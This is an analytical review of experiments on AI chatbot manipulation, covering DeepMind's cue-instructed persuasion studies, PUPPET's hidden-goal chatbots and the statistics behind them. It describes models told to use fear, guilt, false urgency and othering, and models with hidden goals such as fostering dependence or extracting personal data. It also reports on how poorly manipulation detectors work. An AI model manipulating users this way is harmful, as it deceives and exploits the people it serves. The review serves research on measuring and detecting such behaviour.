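In the investing experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the US and UK versions, the steady fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. Participants could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on the split they had chosen. In the health experiments, participants compared two fictitious supplements, and could then ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

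### What counted as a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into two yes-or-no outcomes. A "belief flip" meant that someone who started out against the model's goal crossed the midpoint of 50. A "strengthened belief" meant that someone who started out neutral or in favour moved at least half the distance to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80, and someone who began at 90 had to reach 95.

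These thresholds make the results easy to read but discard a lot of information. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a fall from 95 to 55 isn't counted at all. The percentages below therefore show how many people crossed a threshold, but are a poor measure of how far they moved.

| Outcome | Cue group | Goal group | Card group | Did the cue and goal groups differ significantly? |
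| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Investing: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Investing: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Investing: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Investing: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
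| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

Talking to the model changed far more minds about investing than reading the cards did, and it also worked better than the cards on policy. On health, beliefs strengthened less in the goal group than in the card group, and only the cue group had significantly more people reverse their beliefs than the card group did.

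The cards given to the control group may explain part of the health result. The health cards included testimonials from an invented focus group, including one from a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes". One of the US policy cards also cited a survey in which more Americans wanted to keep funding public broadcasting than to stop. A comparison with these cards cannot measure the effect of social proof, because the control group received some too.

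The goal group also rated the model less helpful in health conversations (2.71 out of 5) than in policy ones (4.25), and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on medical topics made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions.

### What the petition and the money measured

Beliefs changed more easily than behaviour. Both groups that talked to the model signed significantly more petitions and staked their bonus significantly more often than the card group. They did not donate significantly more, ask for more advice or buy more supplement trials.

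Even the two positive results for petition signing partly measure the change in belief a second time. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the model or the cards had argued for. If a conversation brings more people over to that side, more of them can sign its petition, even if nobody becomes more willing to sign petitions.

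The bonus went into the split the person had already chosen, even if the model had advised the opposite. Staking more therefore shows that people were more willing to act on their own plan. The bet was also reasonable, because a $1 stake could become $2, stay at $1 or fall to $0.50, for an average return of about $1.17 if the three outcomes were equally likely.

### Results in different countries

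Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results about manipulation from one region may not hold in another. That is plausible, but these tests pooled all three groups, including the people who only read cards. The tests would give the same result if Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whatever they had read. Showing that manipulation works differently in India would require comparing, across countries, the difference in outcomes between people who used the model and people who only read cards. The policies and funds also varied by country, which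 could explain some of the differences.

### Eight cues and an uncertain judge

A language-model judge searched every model response in the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, social conformity pressure, blaming or disparaging an outside group ("othering and maligning"), raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, and raising doubts about the user's own perception.

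The definition of false urgency covers pressing someone to decide by emphasising a limited timeframe, even if the deadline is real. A truthful reminder that a consultation closes on Friday could count, depending on how much pressure the judge sees in it.

To validate the judge, external experts labelled clear examples of each cue and of its absence. The judge's labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time, with a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938.

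The researchers then built a harder set from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two lay raters labelled each response using written definitions. On this set, the judge's accuracy was 57.3% and its precision was 0.699. Experts also labelled a small sample of the same cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters, which is slightly worse than chance.

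Akbulut and colleagues take the higher of the two figures as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of the cues than lay people have. But an alpha of 0.15 is very low, which suggests that neither people nor machines can reliably sort the borderline cases with these definitions.

The judge's totals are still informative. The researchers also generated conversations between the model and simulated users, and when they told the model simply to help the user decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of its responses. Among real participants, it flagged 8.8% of responses in the goal group and 30.3% in the cue group. Even if every flag in the simulated conversations was wrong, false alarms at that rate could not explain most of the flags in either group. The main risk is that persuasive text may contain more borderline cases than helpful text and so produce more false alarms.

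Most of the cues were appeals to fear or guilt, or othering. Conformity pressure was less common, so the totals are a much better measure of emotional pressure than of social proof.

### More cues, similar outcomes

The share of responses with a manipulative cue more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the cue group and the goal group. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate does not consistently predict how well the manipulation works, and that evaluators have to measure both.

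The recommendation is sound, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a non-significant result does not rule out a real difference. In the policy experiments, the rate of belief flips was about three percentage points higher in the cue group than in the goal group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +10.

The two groups were also less different than 30.3% and 8.8% suggest, because every conversation had several responses. If a conversation has five responses and the cues occur independently, the share of people who see at least one cue is

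$$1-(1-0.303)^5\approx 84\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.088)^5\approx 37\%.$$

The real shares are probably lower, because cues tend to cluster in the same conversations. But on these figures, more than a third of the goal group saw a cue, and about a sixth of the cue group did not. If seeing a cue made a person 10 percentage points more likely to flip, the two groups would differ by only about five points (10% of the 47-point gap in exposure), well inside the confidence interval. The experiment is therefore compatible with cues having no effect or a substantial one.

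In investing and health, by contrast, the cue group had significantly more belief change on one investing outcome and both health outcomes. The manipulative instructions had their clearest effect in health, where the gap in flips was 14 percentage points. However, the researchers did not count manipulative cues in the investing or health conversations, because they had validated the judge only on policy.

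Fear or false promises might have caused that gap. The model in the goal group was also told not to deceive or invent misinformation, so the gap might also have arisen because the model in the cue group made claims that the goal group's model avoided. The cue group also found the health conversations a little more helpful (3.16 versus 2.71 out of 5), and a more helpful conversation may persuade more people by itself.

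### Why fear went with less belief change

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues occurred in the conversations where people changed their minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change, while othering and raising doubts about the user's environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating.

The correlations cannot show that blaming outsiders makes manipulation more effective or that appealing to fear makes it less effective, because the model chose when to use each cue while reading the user's replies.

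An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 users are receptive and 1,000 are resistant. Without a fear appeal, 60% of receptive users and 20% of resistant users change their minds. A fear appeal raises both rates by five percentage points. Because receptive users are easier to persuade without one, the model uses fear appeals on only 10% of them, compared with 60% of resistant users.

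| | Receptive users who changed | Resistant users who changed | Everyone who changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a fear appeal | 65 of 100 | 150 of 600 | 215 of 700 (31%) |
| Without one | 540 of 900 | 80 of 400 | 620 of 1,300 (48%) |

Fear made every kind of user more likely to change their minds, but overall, users who received it changed their minds much less often than users who did not. An analyst who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that fear backfires.

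Longer conversations could create the same pattern. A stubborn user may argue for ten turns instead of five, which gives the model more chances to use a fear appeal. Topics can also distort the results. If a policy makes it easy to blame the rich and people hold weak opinions about it, othering will seem persuasive even if it isn't.

Chance could also explain these correlations. The researchers tested at least four cues against at least four outcomes, which gives 16 or more correlations, and did not correct for that number. Even if no cue were associated with any outcome, on average about one correlation would pass the usual 5% threshold.

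Researchers could easily use the simulated users to check whether resistance leads the model to use fear appeals. Akbulut and colleagues instructed some of these users to accept the assistant's suggestions and others to challenge them. If the model used more fear appeals with the challengers, that would support the explanation based on resistance. Finding out how fear appeals affect people would still require assigning the appeals at random.

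Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and calls for more research. For now, it is better to treat the correlations as hypotheses to test in experiments.

### When propensity and efficacy disagree about a model

Some safety tests measure only how often a model tries to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test in which a model talks to a simulated user about one of 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people. A separate model decides whether each message tries to persuade. This is quick and puts no one at risk, but it cannot measure whether a real person would be convinced. It also counts any attempt at persuasion, including one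 that relies only on reasoned argument.

A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade users of clearly harmful ideas, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no significant increase in manipulative efficacy over earlier models. These findings are compatible because a model can become more willing to argue for harmful ideas without becoming better at convincing people. The two tests also used different topics.

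Whether a model triggers an alert can therefore depend on which measure the company uses. Google DeepMind assesses severe manipulation risk by outcome harms, so its threshold is based on efficacy. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI baseline but did not reach the alert threshold. A threshold for process harm would have to use a measure of propensity, such as the share of responses that contained a cue when none was requested, which was 8.8%.

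### PUPPET's hidden goals

The DeepMind experiments compared groups, while Shen and colleagues asked whether a detector's score for a single conversation predicts how much that user's belief changed.

The study's 1,035 participants came from the US and the UK. Each chose an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, those who chose "Should I start investing?" rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then talked to GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again.

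Each person was randomly assigned to one of six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or meant to benefit the user, and it either did or did not receive a profile of the user's circumstances, personality and values. The harmful goals included making the user dependent on the chatbot, extracting personal data and selling things. In the other two, a neutral assistant presented both sides, again with or without the profile.

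When the chatbot had a hidden goal, the software offered it three randomly selected tactics at each turn: one emotional, one based on attention or framing, and one based on social norms. The chatbot could use one of them or none. The possible tactics included fear, scarcity and bandwagon appeals. Because the offers were random, an analyst could compare users according to which tactics the software had offered the chatbot. The chatbot's tendency to reserve fear appeals for stubborn users would not distort this comparison, an advantage that the DeepMind correlations lack.

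The instructions worked. In a small sample of conversations, human annotators rated how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden goal, giving an average of 4.54 out of 5 when it had one and 1.42 when it did not. A language-model judge's ratings showed a much smaller difference, at 2.17 and 1.17.

The average change of 15.7 points includes all six conditions, even the neutral ones, so it does not measure how much manipulation moved people. Shen and colleagues repeated the study on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an average change of 15.8 points, which they consider evidence that the effect of covert steering generalises across models. However, the similar averages show only that ratings moved about as much with either chatbot. To show that steering works equally well with both, they would have to compare the hidden-goal conditions with the neutral ones for each chatbot.

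### Detector scores and the size of the shift

Shen and colleagues then scored all 1,035 conversations with methods from earlier research, including PersuSafety, MentalManip, AI-LieDar (for testing whether models sacrifice truth to achieve a goal) and CLAIM (for detecting manipulation in courtroom dialogue). They correlated each score with the absolute size of the user's belief shift.

| Score | Scale | Correlation with size of shift |
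| --- | --- | --- |
| PersuSafety: how persuasive the conversation is | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| PersuSafety: any unethical strategy | No or yes | −0.023 |
| Ethics: truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Ethics: authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 |
| Ethics: fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 |
| Ethics: average of the three | 1 to 5 | −0.021 |
| AI-LieDar | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.007 |
| CLAIM | No or yes | 0.039 |
| MentalManip | No or yes | −0.022 |

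Only the first correlation is statistically significant, and it comes from a question about persuasion in general. With 1,035 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true values of the others are probably within about 0.1 of zero. These scores therefore have little to do with how much the users' ratings moved.

Shen and colleagues add that the detectors may still find deceptive or manipulative language, as intended. But they also describe existing computational judges in general as linguistic classifiers rather than predictors of behaviour, and the table is not enough evidence for such a broad claim.

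One reason is that they had GPT-4o produce every score, using prompts from the earlier papers, instead of running the original detectors. The MentalManip row therefore shows how GPT-4o answers a MentalManip prompt, and a classifier trained on the MentalManip dataset might do better or worse. GPT-4o had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, so it was scoring its own output.

The absolute shift is also an odd outcome for testing a manipulation detector. It can be large because the chatbot won the user over or because the user noticed the pressure and moved the other way. A neutral assistant can also cause a large shift by telling someone an important fact. A perfect detector would give that conversation a score of zero, which would lower its correlation with the size of the shift. Shift towards the hidden goal would be a fairer outcome. The persuasiveness score had a correlation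 of 0.095 with the signed shift, which distinguishes rises from falls. But the signed shift doesn't measure movement towards the hidden goal, because a rise is a success for some goals and a failure for others.

Absolute shifts also include noise. Few people can place a slider at exactly the same point twice. If a person's view never changes, but each of their ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of $e$, the average absolute shift is

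$$\frac{2e}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13\,e$$

If the errors in each rating follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would create an average "shift" of about 11 points even if nobody changed their mind. No group in PUPPET rated the statement twice without a conversation in between, so the actual amount of noise is unknown.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain eight correlations this close to zero. The signed shifts have a standard deviation of 22.4 points, or a variance of about 502, and rating errors of 10 points would account for 200 of that. A detector with a correlation of 0.30 with people's real changes would then have a correlation of about 0.23 with the measured ones. The loss could be greater for absolute shifts. Even so, it is much more likely that the scores do not predict the size of the shift, at least for GPT-4o and these everyday questions.

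### Can language models predict the shift directly?

If counting tactics does not work, an auditor could instead ask a model how much the user's belief changed. Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation, the statement and the user's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. They subtracted the starting rating from the prediction to get the predicted shift. They also tried giving the models the user's profile.

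| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Correlation with profile added | Average error without profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.33 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.55 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.87 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.64 points |

Correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 look far better than the detectors', and Shen and colleagues say these results show that the conversation itself contains meaningful information about belief change. Knowing the user's age, income and personality made little difference, except for DeepSeek.

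The results in the last column are much less impressive. A rule that predicts no change for anybody would have an average error of 15.7 points, which is the average absolute shift. GPT-4o beat that rule by a little over a point, DeepSeek tied with it, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse.

The correlations have a more serious problem, because the models had access to each user's starting rating. Suppose a model ignores the conversation and always predicts a final rating of 50. It predicts a fall of 40 points for a user who started at 90 and a rise of 30 for a user who started at 20. Those predictions will often get the direction right, because someone at 100 can only stay or go down, and someone who dragged the slider too far the first time will probably land closer to their usual opinion the second time. Statisticians use the term regression to the mean for this tendency of extreme scores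 to be followed by less extreme ones.

It is possible to calculate how well the useless model would do. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the ratings, which for simplicity is the same before and after, and $s_\Delta$ the standard deviation of the shifts. The correlation between the useless model's predictions and the actual shifts is

$$r=\frac{s_\Delta}{2s}.$$

The shifts in PUPPET have a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, $r$ is 0.45, and if they have a standard deviation of 30 points, $r$ is 0.37. Both standard deviations would be ordinary on a 100-point scale, and the resulting correlations span nearly the same range as those of the four models. A model could therefore have achieved most or all of its correlation without using the conversation.

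The models may still have used the conversations. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 for personalised chatbots with harmful goals, while none of the four models exceeded 0.34 for personalised chatbots with beneficial goals. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies make belief change easier to predict. But by the same formula, the useless model would do better in conditions where opinions moved more, so the pattern is weak evidence that the models used the conversations.

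The conversations also include the user's replies, and some of these come close to stating that the user's beliefs changed, such as "You've convinced me, I'll start investing." An auditor can use such replies to estimate belief change from old conversations without surveying anyone. They are much less useful for predicting which messages will manipulate people, because the user writes them after the message has worked.

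The detectors did not have the starting rating, and Shen and colleagues compared their scores with absolute shifts but compared the predicting models with signed shifts. The gap between 0.137 and 0.460 is therefore very weak evidence about which approach is better. A fair test would begin with a formula that predicts the final rating from the starting rating alone. Researchers would then add a detector's score or a model's prediction and measure how much the error falls for people whose data they had not used to fit the formula. Repeating the test without the user's replies would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the chatbot's messages.

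PUPPET still supports the narrower conclusion that an auditor should not take a high score from one of these prompts as evidence that a user's belief changed, or a low score as evidence that it didn't. Whether language models can do better remains open until someone compares them with the starting rating alone.

### Short conversations with low stakes

In both studies, participants gave their final ratings right after a single conversation, so neither study measured how long changes in opinion lasted. Measuring this is feasible. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. That chatbot used evidence to persuade people, however, and a belief produced by fear or a false impression of majority support might fade faster.

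The stakes were low by design. The DeepMind participants risked at most a few dollars on fictional non-profits, funds and supplements. Shen and colleagues excluded topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and note that their data may underestimate manipulation in more serious situations. Low-stakes experiments could also overestimate it, because people may move a slider for an imaginary fund but be much more careful with their pension. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

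Neither study tested a long relationship with a chatbot. A stranger who talks to a chatbot for 10 turns has no habit of confiding in it and little to lose by ending the conversation. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may trust it more, and the chatbot may have learned which appeals work on them. PUPPET's profiles are a poor substitute for this history because a questionnaire about values and personality doesn't show what has persuaded the person before.

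Google DeepMind has released the materials needed to repeat its experiments, so other researchers could add a follow-up survey or a series of conversations at modest cost. Raising the stakes would be harder, and King says the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

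## Separating the effect of a cue from the rest of the message

An experiment that compares people who talked to an AI with people who didn't can show that the conversation changed minds, but not that fear or an appeal to the majority caused the change, because the conversation also supplied facts, answered objections and held people's attention for several minutes. Sorting the conversations by the cues in them doesn't isolate a cue's effect either. Google DeepMind, for example, found ambiguous correlations between cues and belief change.

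An experiment with political petitions suggests how large the mistake could be. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 9,950 UK adults talk to an AI model and then invited them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. People whose model was instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage were between 16.2 and 20.6 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. A third group, whose model concentrated on facts about the issue, was also 16.2 points more likely to sign than the control group. Without that third group, a researcher might credit emotion with the whole effect. The emotional instructions added at most about four points over a factual conversation, and with roughly 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could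 produce a gap of nearly that size.

### Crossing the two cues

A factorial design varies two or more things independently, so that every combination occurs. To test arousal and social proof, researchers could write four versions of the answer about the sleep tablet and randomly give each person one. The numbers below are invented examples of the average shift in belief towards taking the tablet, in points out of 100.

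| | No claim about other people | "Most people your age choose this tablet" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm wording | A = 4 | B = 6 |
| Alarming wording | C = 7 | D = 12 |

The average effect of each cue uses all four groups:

$$\text{arousal}=\frac{(C-A)+(D-B)}{2}=\frac{3+6}{2}=4.5$$

$$\text{social proof}=\frac{(B-A)+(D-C)}{2}=\frac{2+5}{2}=3.5$$

The interaction is the extra effect of combining them:

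$$\text{interaction}=(D-C)-(B-A)=5-2=3$$

Here the claim about other people moves alarmed readers 3 points more than calm ones, perhaps because frightened people look to others for guidance. An experiment that tested one cue at a time would miss this difference.

All four versions must state the same facts about the tablet, including the 30% chance of grogginess, and the alarming wording must not exaggerate them. Versions A and C should also recommend the tablet, and should include a harmless fact, such as the pack size, to balance the extra information in the claim about what most people chose. If possible, that claim should be true, so researchers can run a pilot and report what most of its participants chose.

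Fixed messages give the best control over the facts, but they persuade less than conversations. In large experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking to GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Researchers who use conversations could give the model a list of facts, forbid it to add others, and count the claims in the transcripts to check that the four versions matched.

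If the messages with and without the cue contain different numbers of claims, adjusting for that number in the analysis may make the estimate of the cue's effect worse. For example, if alarmed people ask more questions and therefore hear more facts, those facts are part of how the alarm changed their minds, and the adjustment would remove that part of the effect.

Researchers should also repeat the design with several products or issues. In an earlier experiment with eight petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaded people clicked a button more times to raise money for the organisation behind their petition. The effect was no longer significant once they excluded a petition about child poverty.

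### Checking that people perceived the cue

After writing the four versions, researchers need to confirm that the alarming ones alarm readers and that those who see the majority claim believe most people choose the tablet. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, where "manipulation" refers to the experimental treatment. Without it, a null result could mean either that fear doesn't persuade people or that nobody was frightened.

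The check should also measure whatever the researchers wanted to keep constant. If readers of the alarming version say they learned more, the wording affected more than their arousal. In the second petition experiment, people rated how strongly they experienced each of seven mechanisms, including emotion, anticipated regret and a growing commitment to act. Most strategies scored highest on the mechanism they targeted.

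Ratings like these are easily biased. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same seven mechanisms to compare an AI fundraiser with professional canvassers. People rated the AI higher on all seven. The AI had been instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, but its lead was larger for making a plan and building commitment than for explaining the impact of a donation. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced rated everything higher.

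Running the check on a separate sample doesn't remove that problem, but it stops a question such as "How frightened did you feel?" from influencing what people then say about the tablet.

### A neutral conversation and a later rating

The experiment also needs a fifth group, which talks to the same AI for about the same time on an unrelated topic and rates the tablet before and after. This group shows how much ratings move when nobody has tried to change them, a figure that PUPPET lacked. Comparing the fifth group with version A measures the effect of a calm, factual message, and comparing the four versions with each other measures the effects of the cues.

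Everyone should rate the tablet again weeks later. People who are agitated may answer differently once they calm down, so an immediate rating can reflect a mood rather than a belief. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The models in that comparison were instructed to provide information rather than to frighten people or cite a majority.

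Researchers who have frightened people ought to explain why afterwards, which complicates the follow-up rating. People who learn that a message was designed to manipulate them may deliberately return to their old view, and the rating would then measure the message and the explanation together. Giving every group the same explanation helps, but the result still won't match what happens outside a study, where nobody explains the manipulation.

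### How many people it takes

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their belief shifts and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 22 points, close to the one in PUPPET, detecting a difference of 3 points takes

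$$n=\frac{2\times 22^2\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{3^2}\approx 843$$

people in each group.

An interaction needs more people because it is a difference between two differences. It combines the errors of four averages instead of two, which doubles the number in the formula:

$$n=\frac{4\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\approx 1{,}686$$

That is 1,686 people for each of the four versions, or about 6,700 in total, plus the neutral group. If the interaction were only 1.5 points, the experiment would need about 27,000 people.

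Measuring the average effects of the two cues takes far fewer participants than measuring their interaction. Half the participants see alarming wording and half see calm wording, so everyone contributes to the estimate for arousal, and everyone also contributes to the estimate for social proof. About 422 people per version, or 1,686 in all, would be enough to detect a 3-point average effect of either cue. A team with a modest budget should therefore design its experiment around the average effects and state in advance that it will probably miss an interaction.

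Follow-ups are expensive because detecting a faded effect takes a large sample. If 40% of a 3-point effect survives for a month, only 1.2 points remain, and a simple comparison of two groups would need about 5,300 people in each to return for the follow-up.

Researchers can easily reduce the sample they need by predicting each person's final rating from the first and comparing the differences between actual and predicted ratings, instead of analysing the change in rating. If the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, this cuts the required sample by a fifth.

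Experiments on this scale are possible, although those on manipulative tactics have been far smaller. In one part of their 2025 research, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods of making a model more persuasive, separately and together, with 27,605 participants. One method trained the model to imitate successful conversations, and the other picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. Picking replies added 2.32 points, imitation added a negligible 0.26, and the two methods did not interact significantly.

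### A hidden goal with and without tactics

In an experiment approved by the University of Hong Kong, 233 people each worked through three everyday decisions with GPT-4o. Some made decisions about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to the AI for at least ten turns.

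The researchers randomly assigned people to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, or an assistant with the same goal and a list of 11 psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that moved to a harmful option, including moves from one harmful option to another.

| Type of decision | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
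| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal made a large difference, and adding the tactics made almost none. The researchers conclude that AI manipulation could become widespread without any expertise in persuasion.

The study's abstract reports a different outcome, which is whether people ended up rating the promoted option above the best one. For purchases, the odds of this were 5.24 times as high with an AI that had a hidden goal as with the neutral assistant, and 7.96 times as high when the AI also had the tactics. For emotional decisions, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. By this measure, the tactics may have made the AI more effective at influencing purchases, although the researchers found no clear evidence that they did.

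The evidence about the hidden goal is fairly strong. Some of the gap between the neutral assistant and those with hidden goals arose because the neutral one gave good advice, which raised the average rating of the best purchase from 6.22 to 7.22 out of 10. But the assistants with hidden goals also lowered that rating, so they did more than fail to help.

The finding that tactics add nothing is much less secure. Each group made only 114 purchase decisions. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding tactics runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 11, and it would be wider if it allowed for each person making three decisions. The assistant that wasn't given a list of tactics was also free to invent some. It was told the user's personality and instructed to reason about their emotions and vulnerabilities, so the experiment measured only the effect of giving a model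 the list.

The assistant with the list also rarely used the cues at issue here. It used urgency in 3.0% of its responses about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional decisions. Invented evidence, the only category on the list that covered a made-up consensus, accounted for 3.9% and 1.9%. The assistant's most common tactic was to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings. Because it rarely frightened anyone or cited a majority, the test can't establish that those cues don't work.

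### A ranking of four cues

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built DarkPatterns-LLM, compared the cues directly. Its 120 participants each completed 12 tasks in which an AI's suggestions appealed to authority, emotional urgency, social proof or altruism, or used neutral wording. Software designed to keep the meaning similar generated the manipulative versions at three levels of intensity.

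The researchers scored people's responses from 0 to 1 on a "behavioral vulnerability index" and estimated how much of the effect remained after a week.

| Wording | Average vulnerability | Persistence after a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Social proof | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Altruism | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Every manipulative version scored more than twice as high as the neutral one, and scores rose with intensity. At face value, emotional urgency was slightly more effective than social proof.

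The trouble starts with the index, which adds up three things:

$$\text{vulnerability}=\alpha_1 C+\alpha_2(1-T)+\alpha_3 E$$

$C$ is whether the person complied with the suggestion, $T$ is "trust calibration" and $E$ is emotional reactivity. Because the index includes $E$, an emotional message can raise the score by making people emotional, even if nobody follows its advice. Asif and colleagues don't give the weights. If they were equal, a rise of 0.12 in emotional reactivity would add 0.04 to the index, the entire gap between emotional urgency and social proof. Compliance rates for each cue would be far more informative than the combined score.

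The trust term may even have the wrong sign. The study records trust calibration as the change in people's trust in AI. If $T$ is that change, a message that makes people trust the AI more will lower their vulnerability score.

Some of the statistics also conflict. Asif and colleagues report an $F$ of 28.41 with 4 and 476 degrees of freedom, and a partial eta squared of 0.41. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that the type of wording explains, after setting aside stable differences between people. It follows directly from the other figures:

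$$\eta_p^2=\frac{4\times 28.41}{4\times 28.41+476}\approx 0.19$$

An effect of 0.41 would require an $F$ of about 83. The study also reports two correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the intensity of the manipulation and the index. The 0.71 may come from individual responses and the 0.90 from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Even the smaller effect would be substantial, but it doesn't support the ranking. The $F$ test checks only whether the five kinds of wording differ somewhere, and the neutral version scored so far below the rest that it could account for the result by itself. Asif and colleagues say they made pairwise comparisons but don't report them for the four cues. "Emotional urgency" also combined fear, scarcity and time pressure, so its score wouldn't isolate arousal even if the index were sound.

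The persistence figures are even harder to interpret. The degrees of freedom imply that every participant saw all five kinds of wording, so a participant's trust in AI a week later reflects the whole set of tasks. The persistence of 0.32 after neutral wording, which contained no manipulation, suggests that much of each figure is unrelated to any cue.

### Information density as a rival explanation

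None of these results would show that a cue worked if the more persuasive messages also contained more facts. Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, is the best-supported rival explanation for AI's effect on opinions.

The main evidence comes from the 2025 experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Telling it to reframe the issue around the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, worked less well than the basic instruction.

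The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also randomised the instructions, not the claims, and an instruction to use evidence may make a model sound more confident or better organised as well as more informative. Instructions to be frightening raise the same problem.

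In a comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as those of elite competitive debaters and take about as long to write them. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, its response time rose from less than one second to 92, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

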